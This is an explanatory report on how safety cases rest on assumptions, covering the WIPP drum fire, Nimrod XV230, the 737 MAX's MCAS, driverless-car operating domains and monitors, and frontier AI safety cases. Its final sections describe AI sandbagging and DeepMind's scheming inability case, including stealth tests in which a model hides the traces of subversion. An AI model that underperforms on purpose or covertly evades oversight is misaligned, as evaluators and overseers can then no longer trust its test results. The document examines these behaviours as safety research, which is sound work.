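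The department's accident investigation board found that the absorbent was a wheat-based cat litter and the packing procedure at Los Alamos had called for an organic product. As at HB-Line, following the procedure didn't keep the assumption true, because a worker could follow it exactly and still pack the kind of drum that WIPP's analysts had assumed would never arrive.

The department's rules for safety analysis had a related gap. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2020), the department's 2007 standard for sites that handle transuranic waste lacked a requirement to check whether chemicals in the waste might react with one another. *Updates to DOE-STD-5506-2007* (Nelson) describes the standard as unique in prescribing assumptions and controls for such waste, so anything it left out could also be missing from the analysis at many sites.

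### What the department changed at WIPP

In 2016 WIPP revised its acceptance criteria to prohibit mixing organic absorbents with oxidising chemicals such as nitrate salts. It also put three checks into its safety analysis as nuclear safety controls:

| Check | What staff look for | Example from Los Alamos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical compatibility | Chemicals in a type of waste that could react dangerously | The plutonium facility used about 275 chemicals |
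| Container assessment | Contents that don't match the records | An X-ray of a container listed as used equipment showed a furnace |
| Oxidising chemicals | Chemicals that supply oxygen, and anything nearby that could burn | The waste might contain nitric acid and several nitrates |

The container assessment is valuable because it uses X-rays, which don't depend on the paperwork. An X-ray can show a furnace, but it probably can't show whether litter is wheat or clay, so the chemical checks still depend heavily on accurate records.

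The new rules also applied to waste that had already passed the old ones. At the end of 2016, 25,690 certified containers were waiting for disposal, about 230 of them already at WIPP. Two large and fairly uniform groups, totaling about 5,300 containers, soon passed the new checks. The rest were harder to check, and Moon and colleagues report that by July 2017 the department had evaluated only 225 other containers since WIPP reopened and had approved 194. At that pace, checking the remaining 20,000 would take more than 40 years, although the department had started with waste from Los Alamos, where each container is a different mixture.

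In one group of 76 containers from Los Alamos, 58 passed all the checks. The other 18 may still have been safe, because a container also fails if its records are too poor to show that it is safe. Repackaging such waste is expensive and can spread contamination. Failing to justify an assumption properly can therefore be expensive even when the assumption is true.

The department was slower to change its general standard. It started a revision in December 2015, but the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2018) found it unfinished in March 2018. In 2020 the Board wrote that the department had focused on keeping reactive waste out of WIPP and had been less consistent at the sites that produce the waste. The Board cited a 2018 event at Idaho National Laboratory, where drums also underwent an unwanted reaction.

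In August 2021, the Department of Energy approved the new edition of its *Preparation of Safety Basis Documents for Transuranic (TRU) Waste Facilities*. Because of the 2014 accident, sites that produce waste must now evaluate its chemical compatibility (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2024). The draft that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2021) reviewed also changed the analyst's starting assumption. Unless data on the waste rule out a chemical reaction, the analyst must assume that a fifth of the affected material escapes, 200 times the fraction in the hypothetical plutonium fire.

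This is a sensible way to treat poor records, because a site has to plan for a serious release unless it has good knowledge of its waste to use instead. But the department's catalogue lists no directive that invokes the standard, so no department-wide order requires sites to use it.

WIPP's criteria have continued to change along with its analysis. The Department of Energy's *Transuranic Waste Acceptance Criteria for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2025) cuts the radioactivity allowed in one type of reinforced container from 1,800 units to 350. It also requires steel filters in the inner pipes of such containers if sites packed them on or after 25 March 2024. Sites may leave the older filters in containers packed earlier, so this time not every new requirement applies to waste that was already packed.

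Better justification would probably have prevented the 2014 release. The compatibility check that WIPP adopted uses a method that the US Environmental Protection Agency published in 1980, and nitrates are well known to make organic material burn more fiercely. Stricter compliance with the packing procedure would not have helped, because the procedure was wrong. Treating the waste differently might also have prevented the release, even if nobody had examined the absorbent. Los Alamos already mixed some of its nitrate salts with cement and let them harden, which leaves much less material that could react with a carelessly chosen absorbent.

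### Nimrod XV230 and thirty years of flying

The false assumption at WIPP concerned one property of the waste, but the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case assumed its conclusion, that the aircraft was safe. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) investigated the loss of Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, just after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The review concluded that fuel had most likely escaped and ignited on a hot air pipe.

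The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the Nimrod's safety case with a team at the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, ending in March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). Haddon-Cave found a widespread belief among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

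A long record without accidents is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than people tend to think. For example, if a hypothetical fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a certain kind of fire, we can be 95% confident that the rate of such fires is below about 1 in 100,000 hours. A fleet flying 10,000 hours a year could still have one every ten years. The aircraft were also younger when much of the record was built up. Seals harden and pipes corrode with age, and Haddon-Cave (2017) lists ignoring these effects among the failings of military safety cases at the time.

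The safety case process should have exposed the gap between the record and the conclusion, because it required listing the hazards, rating each one and showing that it was under control. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's finding that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" (unresolved) and 30% "Unclassified" (without a risk rating). A hazard could be both, so the two figures may overlap, but the analysis was unfinished for at least 40% of the hazards.

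It is hard to see how anyone could read those figures as evidence that the aircraft was safe unless they already believed it was. Without that belief, a reader would have to treat each open hazard as a possible cause of a crash rather than as unfinished paperwork.

The way the team gathered evidence made the belief harder to dislodge. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Haddon-Cave's description of the work as "archaeological". The team searched for old design data and other historical documents instead of analysing the aircraft afresh, and its task was to show that the Nimrod was safe, not to look for gaps. The original designers' documents would naturally record why they had thought the design acceptable, but they were a poor place to look for dangers the designers had missed or that had developed since.

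The independent adviser, the ministry's own team or the audits might have caught the problem. Haddon-Cave later complained that audits in this system examined only the process and that the people who operated the aircraft contributed too little. An auditor can approve a hazard log after checking that it exists, has the right columns and went to the right meeting, without asking what the open entries mean. UK Judiciary's *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, a speech by Haddon-Cave, also mentions reorganisation and budget cuts that distracted the ministry between 2000 and 2005.

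### What changed after the Nimrod review

The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, 62 in full and 18 in principle, according to slides by the Military Aviation Authority (2014). In response to the recommendations, the ministry set up that authority in April 2010 as a regulator separate from the teams that buy and maintain aircraft. In a statement on the government's response, Haddon-Cave (*Nimrod Review*, 2009) also welcomed a new approach to safety cases and a system of "duty holders", named people who are personally responsible for the safety of the aircraft under their command.

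The ministry rejected four recommendations, including one to rename safety cases "risk cases". It may have been right to keep the name, because a team that believes its aircraft is safe could write a complacent risk case just as easily.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's view that a careful safety case would have led to the fire risks being "identified and dealt with", and would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. The first claim is convincing, because fuel near a hot pipe is the kind of danger a hazard analysis exists to find. The second also depends on the ministry acting in time. It had about eighteen months between the end of the safety case and the fire. That was probably long enough, since it could have suspended air-to-air refuelling while engineers worked on a permanent fix.

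Better maintenance might have reduced the chance of a leak, but mechanics couldn't give special attention to a danger that the safety case had missed. A design that kept fuel away from hot surfaces would have protected the crew whatever the safety case concluded. But somebody would have had to recognise the hazard before they could justify paying for that change on an old aircraft.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

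Unlike the Nimrod team, Boeing identified the hazard that led to the 737 MAX accidents. Its analysts considered what would happen if a new automatic system moved the controls when it shouldn't, and assumed the pilots would deal with it.

The system was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. MCAS countered this by adjusting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS would act again five seconds later.

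NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing assessed the danger. NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation accidents. Boeing had assumed that:

- pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counteract it with the normal controls, without a special procedure;
- doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength;
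- pilots would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the control column; and
- trained crews would follow the emergency steps they had memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance. According to the guidance, the forces pilots feel after a failure are "not considered to exist for any significant duration", because pilots will adjust the aircraft at once.

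Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator. Its engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which could make MCAS act by mistake. Such a fault would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. A crew with a faulty sensor would therefore have to diagnose several problems at once, while the pilots in the simulator had only one.

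### One sensor and one assumption

The assumption about pilots affected the aircraft's design. Because Boeing expected pilots to respond in time, it classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". If Boeing had classified it as catastrophic, the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe would probably have prohibited a design in which one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS.

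A rough calculation shows how much depended on the crews. Suppose a false reading activates MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours (an invented figure), and crews fail to recover 1 time in 100. The chance of a crash from this cause is:

*0.00001 × 0.01 = 0.0000001 per flight hour*

That is 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the usual limit for catastrophic failures. To meet the limit, crews could fail no more than once in 10,000 times. The handbook that nuclear analysts use gives a rate of about 3 in 1,000 for even a simple slip made without the distraction of a vibrating column and several alarms.

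Training and checklists were supposed to keep the assumption true. Boeing expected crews to recognise a "runaway stabilizer" and follow the existing procedure, which includes moving two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim and then adjusting the stabiliser by hand. NTSB looked at three flights on which a faulty reading activated MCAS:

| Flight | Difference between the sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
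| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | About 20° | Countered several movements, used the cutout switches, reversed them, then used them again | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, the last few only partly | Crashed, killing 189 |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | About 59° | Apparently used the cutout switches after the second movement, then reconnected the trim | Crashed, killing 157 |

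None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed safely. The assumption that the forces would be short-lived also proved false. The crew of the Ethiopian flight had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level, even after apparently disconnecting the trim, because the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down.

These three flights can't give a reliable failure rate for pilots in general, and when NTSB published its recommendations, it stressed that it had not analysed the pilots' actions. But the flights do show that the simulator tests left out an important factor. NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the crew.

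### What the FAA and Congress changed

After the first crash, the FAA tried to strengthen the procedure. An emergency directive of 7 November 2018 added to the flight manual a description of the effects of a false sensor reading, and told pilots to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months later. The crew discussed the switches and seem to have used them, so they knew some of the procedure, but that wasn't enough to save the aircraft. The FAA then grounded the MAX with an emergency order (FAA, 2021).

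The change to the manual between the two crashes was a partial attempt to keep the assumption true, and it failed. Longer simulator training with the full set of alerts might have done more, but the aircraft's safety would still have depended on two people diagnosing the problem quickly under great stress.

A design that compared the two sensors would have been more dependable. They disagreed by 20° on one aircraft and 59° on the other, which a computer can easily detect. When the FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, it required software that compares the sensors and limits how often MCAS can act, so a single bad reading should no longer start the sequence that the crews had to stop.

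Better justification might have led to that design much earlier. If Boeing had tested pilots with a false sensor reading and all the alerts it triggers, some would probably have responded too slowly. The "major" classification and the reliance on one sensor would then have been hard to defend. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure whenever they assume that pilots will respond promptly. It wanted the FAA to apply this to other airliners, which might rely on the same assumptions. It did not claim that better justification would have prevented the crashes.

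The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots, and then to re-examine the assumptions its guidance allowed. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had reported that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular system, and that the qualitative methods weren't very satisfactory. In 2019, the NTSB thought that better methods probably existed but that certification still didn't require them.

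Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command, including the ways it can fail. It also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless their alerting systems helped pilots decide what to do first, a requirement close to another of the NTSB's recommendations. When the deadline arrived, Congress relaxed it so that Boeing could finish certifying two more versions of the MAX, and required extra safeguards across the MAX family instead.

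The FAA's 2024 guidance still allows assumptions about pilots, but it sets conditions on recognisable signs and workload that address what went wrong on the MAX. The FAA sees no feasible way to quantify crew errors, so although a manufacturer can show that pilots coped in a realistic simulator, it can't show that they would fail less often than once in 10,000 times. If a design's safety depends on a figure like that, the manufacturer has good reason to change the design.

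## How are the conditions of use fixed for vehicles and machines that contain AI?

Boeing's engineers wrote the rules by which MCAS moved the stabiliser, so they could work out exactly which sensor readings would trigger it. With a learned component, such as the software that recognises pedestrians for a driverless car, engineers train it on examples instead of writing its rules, then test it on further examples. The car's safety case therefore needs the extra condition that the component's inputs in service resemble those used to train and test it.

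### A condition without a unit

Statisticians usually state this condition as an assumption that the data are "independent and identically distributed", meaning that each new input is drawn independently from the same population as the training data. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) warn in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that performance can fall rapidly when the assumption fails, and even minor changes in the data can matter. They expect the data in service to differ slightly from the training data in any physical system, because of sensor noise, production tolerances and recalibration.

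Operators could measure the seawater temperature at Millstone and count the canisters in the glovebox, but there is no comparable unit for measuring resemblance. A picture of a street contains millions of numbers, and the AI may produce very different results for two streets that look alike to a person.

A good test score also doesn't show that a detector works on every kind of input. A detector could find 99.9% of the pedestrians in its tests but miss everyone carrying a large sheet of cardboard. If such people make up 1 in 10,000 of the test pictures, missing all of them lowers the score by only 0.01 percentage points. Engineers therefore usually describe the permitted conditions in terms that people can measure, such as speed and rainfall, and hope that the inputs stay familiar within them.

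### The operational design domain

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which designers intend an automated system to operate. For a driverless taxi, it might be the streets of one city, at up to 50 km/h, by day or night, in anything from dry weather to heavy rain. The safety case covers the taxi only inside that domain. The idea comes from the car industry, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has extended it to any AI-based system, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026).

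A list of ranges can include combinations of conditions that nobody has tested. Suppose engineers tested the taxi at up to 50 km/h in dry weather but only up to 30 km/h in heavy rain. If they write the domain as "up to 50 km/h, dry to heavy rain", it includes driving at 50 km/h in heavy rain. Christensen and colleagues write that although the range of a single parameter can be fairly obvious, the connections between parameters can be almost impossible to define in advance.

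They propose deriving the domain from recorded data. Each recorded condition that engineers accept becomes an anchor point. A formula then gives any new condition x a score between 0 and 1 for its closeness to each anchor, and combines the scores:

*α(x) = 1 − (1 − α1(x)) × (1 − α2(x)) × … × (1 − αN(x))*

The new condition is inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold, say 0.6. In an invented example with three anchors, driving at 28 km/h in heavy rain scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so α is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.73 and the condition is inside. Driving at 50 km/h in heavy rain scores 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so α is 0.28 and the condition is outside.

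This measures resemblance as a number that a computer can check while the machine is running. But it covers only the recorded parameters, so a street full of people in carnival costumes could score well if the data recorded only ordinary features such as weather and time of day. Engineers set the threshold by limiting how often the method wrongly excludes acceptable conditions. The method is guaranteed to exclude unacceptable conditions only if they are already in the data.

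The United Nations' new rules on automated driving have a similar gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, pointed out that the ODD doesn't include a definition of traffic behaviour. If drivers in a city began to behave differently, the taxi could still formally be inside its ODD.

### Parts designed for an unknown vehicle

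Carmakers buy many parts from suppliers who don't know which vehicles the parts will go into. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, a supplier can develop such a part as a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes what the vehicle will require of the part and how the carmaker will install it, and records these assumptions of use. The carmaker then has to check them against the real vehicle, much as a railway does with the conditions in a signalling supplier's safety case. If an assumption doesn't hold, somebody must change the vehicle or the part, or show that the difference doesn't matter.

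The supplier of a pedestrian detector might assume that the camera is between 1.2 and 1.5 metres above the road and delivers 30 pictures a second. A carmaker can check the height with a tape measure. But if it wants to mount the camera at 1.9 metres on a van, it needs new tests or access to the training data to find out whether the detector still works from there. The carmaker also has to know when the supplier retrains the detector, a problem that Lee and colleagues raise for applications built on another company's AI model.

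Regulators are considering the same division of work. In October 2026, UK officials presented a paper to a UN working group on approving automated driving systems separately from the vehicles they go into. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, the paper listed fewer repeated assessments as a benefit, and unclear legal responsibility and withheld information as possible problems.

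ISO 26262 mainly concerns malfunctions, but a learned detector can miss a pedestrian without malfunctioning. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers from performance limitations and foreseeable misuse, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) explains.

### One indicator, from assumption to response

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, requires companies to keep checking their safety cases against data from machines in service. They do this with safety performance indicators. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, describe an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, linked to a particular claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false, but the claim can also be false when the quantity has not crossed it.

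Companies that follow UL 4600 need leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, as well as crash counts. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes a software tool that links indicators to a safety case's assumptions as well as its claims, which is close to what Leveson proposed.

In a hypothetical fleet of driverless taxis, a taxi travelling at 50 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 23 metres to stop. The safety case therefore claims that the camera software detects pedestrians at least 25 metres away in all but 1 in 1,000 encounters. Once a taxi's laser scanner has confirmed a pedestrian at close range, engineers can check this claim by looking back through the recording to find when the camera software first detected that person.

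If the fleet has 20,000 encounters a week, the claim allows an average of 20 late detections. The weekly count varies by chance, so a threshold of 21 would cause a false alarm in more than two weeks out of five. A threshold of 35 would cause one about every 13 years. If the true rate doubled to 40 a week, the count would reach 35 in about four weeks out of five.

When the count reaches 35, managers limit the taxis to 30 km/h within a day. At that speed a taxi can stop in 10 metres, so passengers and pedestrians no longer depend on detection at 25 metres while engineers look for the cause. Ratiu and colleagues describe responses that range from lowering the speed to shrinking the operating area to grounding the whole fleet. The time available to respond depends partly on the fleet's size, since a larger fleet meets more pedestrians each day.

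An early sign is useful only if it is related to real crashes. The European Commission tested several possible indicators on driving data containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead performed best, with a score of 0.883, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is good enough to help compare fleets but not to judge a single trip, because crashes are so rare compared with normal driving that most alarms would be false.

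### What a runtime monitor must specify

The indicator above works over weeks and across a fleet. A runtime monitor checks an assumption inside one machine while it is running. Its designers have to specify the same things, but the response must come much faster:

| What to specify | Fleet indicator | Monitor in one taxi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumption | The camera software detects 999 in 1,000 pedestrians by 25 metres | Visibility is at least 40 metres when driving at 50 km/h |
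| Signal and update rate | Late detections, counted weekly | Estimated visibility, updated ten times a second |
| Threshold | 35 in a week | Two readings in a row below 51 metres |
| Response | Limit the fleet to 30 km/h | Slow to 30 km/h, and pull over if the fog gets worse |
| Deadline | One day | 3 seconds |
| Who resolves the event | A safety manager, once engineers have found the cause | A remote operator, who decides whether the taxi may continue |

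These choices depend on one another. Slowing gently from 50 to 30 km/h takes 2.8 seconds and two readings take another 0.2, during which the taxi travels about 34 metres. If visibility falls by 1 metre for every 3 metres driven, it drops by about 11 metres over that distance, so the monitor has to act when visibility is 51 metres instead of 40. With only one reading a second, the taxi would travel 59 metres and the threshold would have to be about 60. A slow monitor therefore needs a wider margin, which will stop or slow the taxi more often in harmless weather.

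Designers can easily overlook who resolves the event. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical machines with learned parts, warns that human intervention gives limited protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to act. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK has proposed that UN regulators consider new requirements for what a vehicle should do when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

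### How monitors fail

A monitor can share a fault with the component it checks, just as the ultrasonic flow meters at Byron shared an error with one another. Dirt on a taxi's windscreen could impair both the pedestrian detector and a visibility estimate from the same camera. The fleet indicator has a related weakness, because it does not count pedestrians whom both the camera software and the laser scanner miss.

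Some monitors are learned components, trained to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Christensen and colleagues left these out of their comparison because such a monitor would need its own training, safety argument and ODD. The safety case would then assume familiar inputs for the monitor as well as for the component it monitors.

False alarms can weaken a monitor over time. If each of 500 taxis runs ten hours a day and stops unnecessarily once every 200 hours, the fleet makes 25 needless stops a day. Managers will be tempted to loosen the threshold, and if they do so without first reviewing the safety case, they may remove the margin that the monitor needs.

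A monitor may also detect a problem too late, or trigger a response that doesn't help. Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves, for example by recording every loss that occurred without a lower-level indicator before it. This is worth doing, but it reveals such a gap in the indicators only after a loss. Fleet operators who also count near misses have a better chance of finding the gap before a loss occurs.

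*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that no response is safe in every situation. For example, stopping at once can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. The choice of response therefore adds another assumption to the safety case.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her before it stopped. Its software then classified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi started to pull over out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

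The taxi was on an ordinary street in the city where Cruise had designed it to drive, so staying inside the ODD did not prevent the injury. Pulling over makes sense after many minor crashes because it keeps the car from blocking traffic, but it is safe only if nobody is trapped under the car. The software did not establish that before moving the car.

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay still after a crash like this one. The company estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is too rare for road tests to find reliably, but if each of the 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 10 million miles in about fifteen weeks.

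California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, over incomplete crash reports. Requiring companies to report failed assumptions protects the public only if the reports are complete.

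### The United Nations rules of 2026

The UN's forum on vehicle regulations approved its first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules are two texts with a shared technical basis. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to put into their own law. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals.

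Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July. It counts as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object, so it could enter into force at the end of January 2027.

Under both texts, the manufacturer must submit a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts, says that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a second law firm's summary, the manufacturer also has to:

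- show that it has identified the hazards and reduced them, so that no unreasonable risk remains;
- describe the ODD, including its geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users;
- validate the system for that domain with simulation, track tests and road tests; and
- monitor vehicles in service, report safety problems and use what it learns to update its view of the hazards.

The rules set no numerical performance limits. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. Like ONR's goal-setting approach, this lets a company choose limits that suit its own system. But two companies could set very different thresholds for the same assumption, and an assessor has to judge whether each is good enough.

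A vehicle can also leave its domain during a trip, for example when fog forms. European rules already require the system to detect the limits of its domain, according to *Automated vehicles* (2026). The UN group is still working out some of what should happen next. In September 2026 the UK listed open questions about when a feature should switch off after leaving the domain and what the vehicle should record afterwards.

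The group will also have to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does the whole driving task. Japan has told the group that such systems make it hard to see how the vehicle reached a decision or to find the cause of an accident. They could also complicate monitoring, because the taxi indicator above relies on a separate record of when the software detected a pedestrian, which an end-to-end model may not produce. Final drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

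### British and American rules

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without human control or monitoring. The authorisation specifies the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle meets this test. This makes part of the ODD a legal limit, much like a reactor's technical specifications. A company must also take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. In 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help enable deployment in the UK.

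US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule specific to automated driving was in force. Sidley's lawyers thought the United States would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and on monitoring after deployment. It is accepting comments until July 2027. NHTSA can also order recalls and require crash reports. According to the US Department of Transportation, it sought approval in 2026 to continue the crash reporting with fewer requirements and more focus on safety-critical information.

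Some states go further. California, for example, requires a company to declare its ODD before it can test or deploy driverless cars. Where a state sets no such condition, the manufacturer mostly chooses the ODD itself, and regulators may examine it only after a crash.

### The three nuclear regulators' paper

In September 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, ONR and NRC jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which sets out non-binding principles. The regulators give most weight to what could happen if the AI fails and how much it can do without a person. Software that suggests which pump to inspect next therefore needs less support than software that controls the pump.

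The paper advises developers to keep using established nuclear engineering principles and to design the wider system to tolerate a failure of the AI. This is sensible because it is so hard to estimate how likely a learned component is to fail. The regulators also want developers to manage the AI throughout its life, since its performance may change as the plant and its data change.

Suppose a learned controller adjusts the cooling of a tank, and a simple thermostat starts emergency cooling at 70°C. Analysts can assume that the controller chooses the worst possible setting at the worst time. If the emergency cooling still keeps the tank safe, they don't have to show that the controller's inputs resemble its training data. The safety case then relies on the thermostat and the emergency cooling, which engineers know how to test. A driverless taxi can't use this solution so easily, because a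 backup that prevents it from hitting pedestrians also has to recognise them.

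## What do safety cases for general-purpose AI models assume, and who keeps it true?

General-purpose AI models, such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, rarely have a backup as simple as the cooling tank's thermostat. They answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks as agents, using tools such as a web browser or a company's computer systems. Safety cases for these models rely mostly on tests of the models themselves, and the test results support a conclusion only if several conditions hold.

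### Four starting conditions

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, treat assumptions as part of a safety case's scope. "Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose systems. Safety cases for them usually depend on four assumptions:

| Condition | Why the case needs it | Who can keep it true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests draw out the model's full ability | A low score shows inability only if the model did its best | The testers |
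| Behaviour in tests matches behaviour in use | Otherwise good conduct in a test says little about conduct at work | The developer, through training and realistic tests |
| The model and its tools stay as tested | A result for one version may not apply to the next | The developer, and any company that adds tools or memory |
| Safeguards stay on | The case credits filters, monitors and human reviewers | The developer, and whoever sets up each use of the model |

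The first two conditions have no close parallel in equipment, because a pump, unlike a person, doesn't work better when an inspector is watching.

Buhl and colleagues turn the third condition into something like an operating limit in their sketch of a safety case for a hypothetical model. The case includes a buffer for one year of expected improvement in prompts and scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools). A second buffer covers further training, up to about 10^25 operations, or a tenth of the 10^26 used in the original training. Once development has used up the buffers, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

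Computation, like the number of canisters in a glovebox, is easier to count than the quantity that matters. The count is useful only if a tenth more computation can't add a dangerous ability, and the safety case must also justify that assumption.

The first condition can fail if the testers lack the right prompts or tools and someone later gets the model to do more than they could. A model can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS on a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that some models could sandbag when prompted to, but that there was not yet evidence that they did so spontaneously. The lack of evidence is limited reassurance, since successful sandbagging looks the same as inability.

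### DeepMind's scheming inability case

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit safety case for a frontier model. Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer didn't intend. They tried to show only that bad aims would not lead to severe harm, not that the model's aims were good.

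Their argument has two steps:

- To cause severe harm, a model with bad aims would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The team supported the second step with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. One stealth test required the model to find an opportunity for subversion, take it and remove the traces. In most of the awareness tests, the model could finish its task only if it noticed that it had to change a configuration file.

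If harm requires both abilities, showing that the model lacks either one is enough. Having two chances to be right is an advantage, but its size depends on whether the two sets of tests could fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the stealth tests missed a real ability, and the same chance for the awareness tests. If the errors are independent, the chance that the tests missed both abilities is:

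*0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01*

Sandbagging could spoil both sets of tests at once, which would put the chance closer to 10%. The same problem arises when a second worker checks the first one's count with the same mistaken expectation.

### What outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people outside the company, who each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another. They then checked its logic, modelled the system it described, looked for other routes to harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three countercases. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield developed with Rushby, so their praise for the method isn't independent evidence that it works.

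DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. The published review includes no reply from DeepMind to the criticisms. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or had meant it as research. They judged it as support for a deployment decision, which is a harsh standard if it was only research. They also praised DeepMind for publishing the case and listing many of its own doubts about it.

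The reviewers' main objection to the first step is that severe harm may not require much stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and caused losses of over $460 million. Ordinary checks failed to stop either mistake, even though nobody was trying to hide it.

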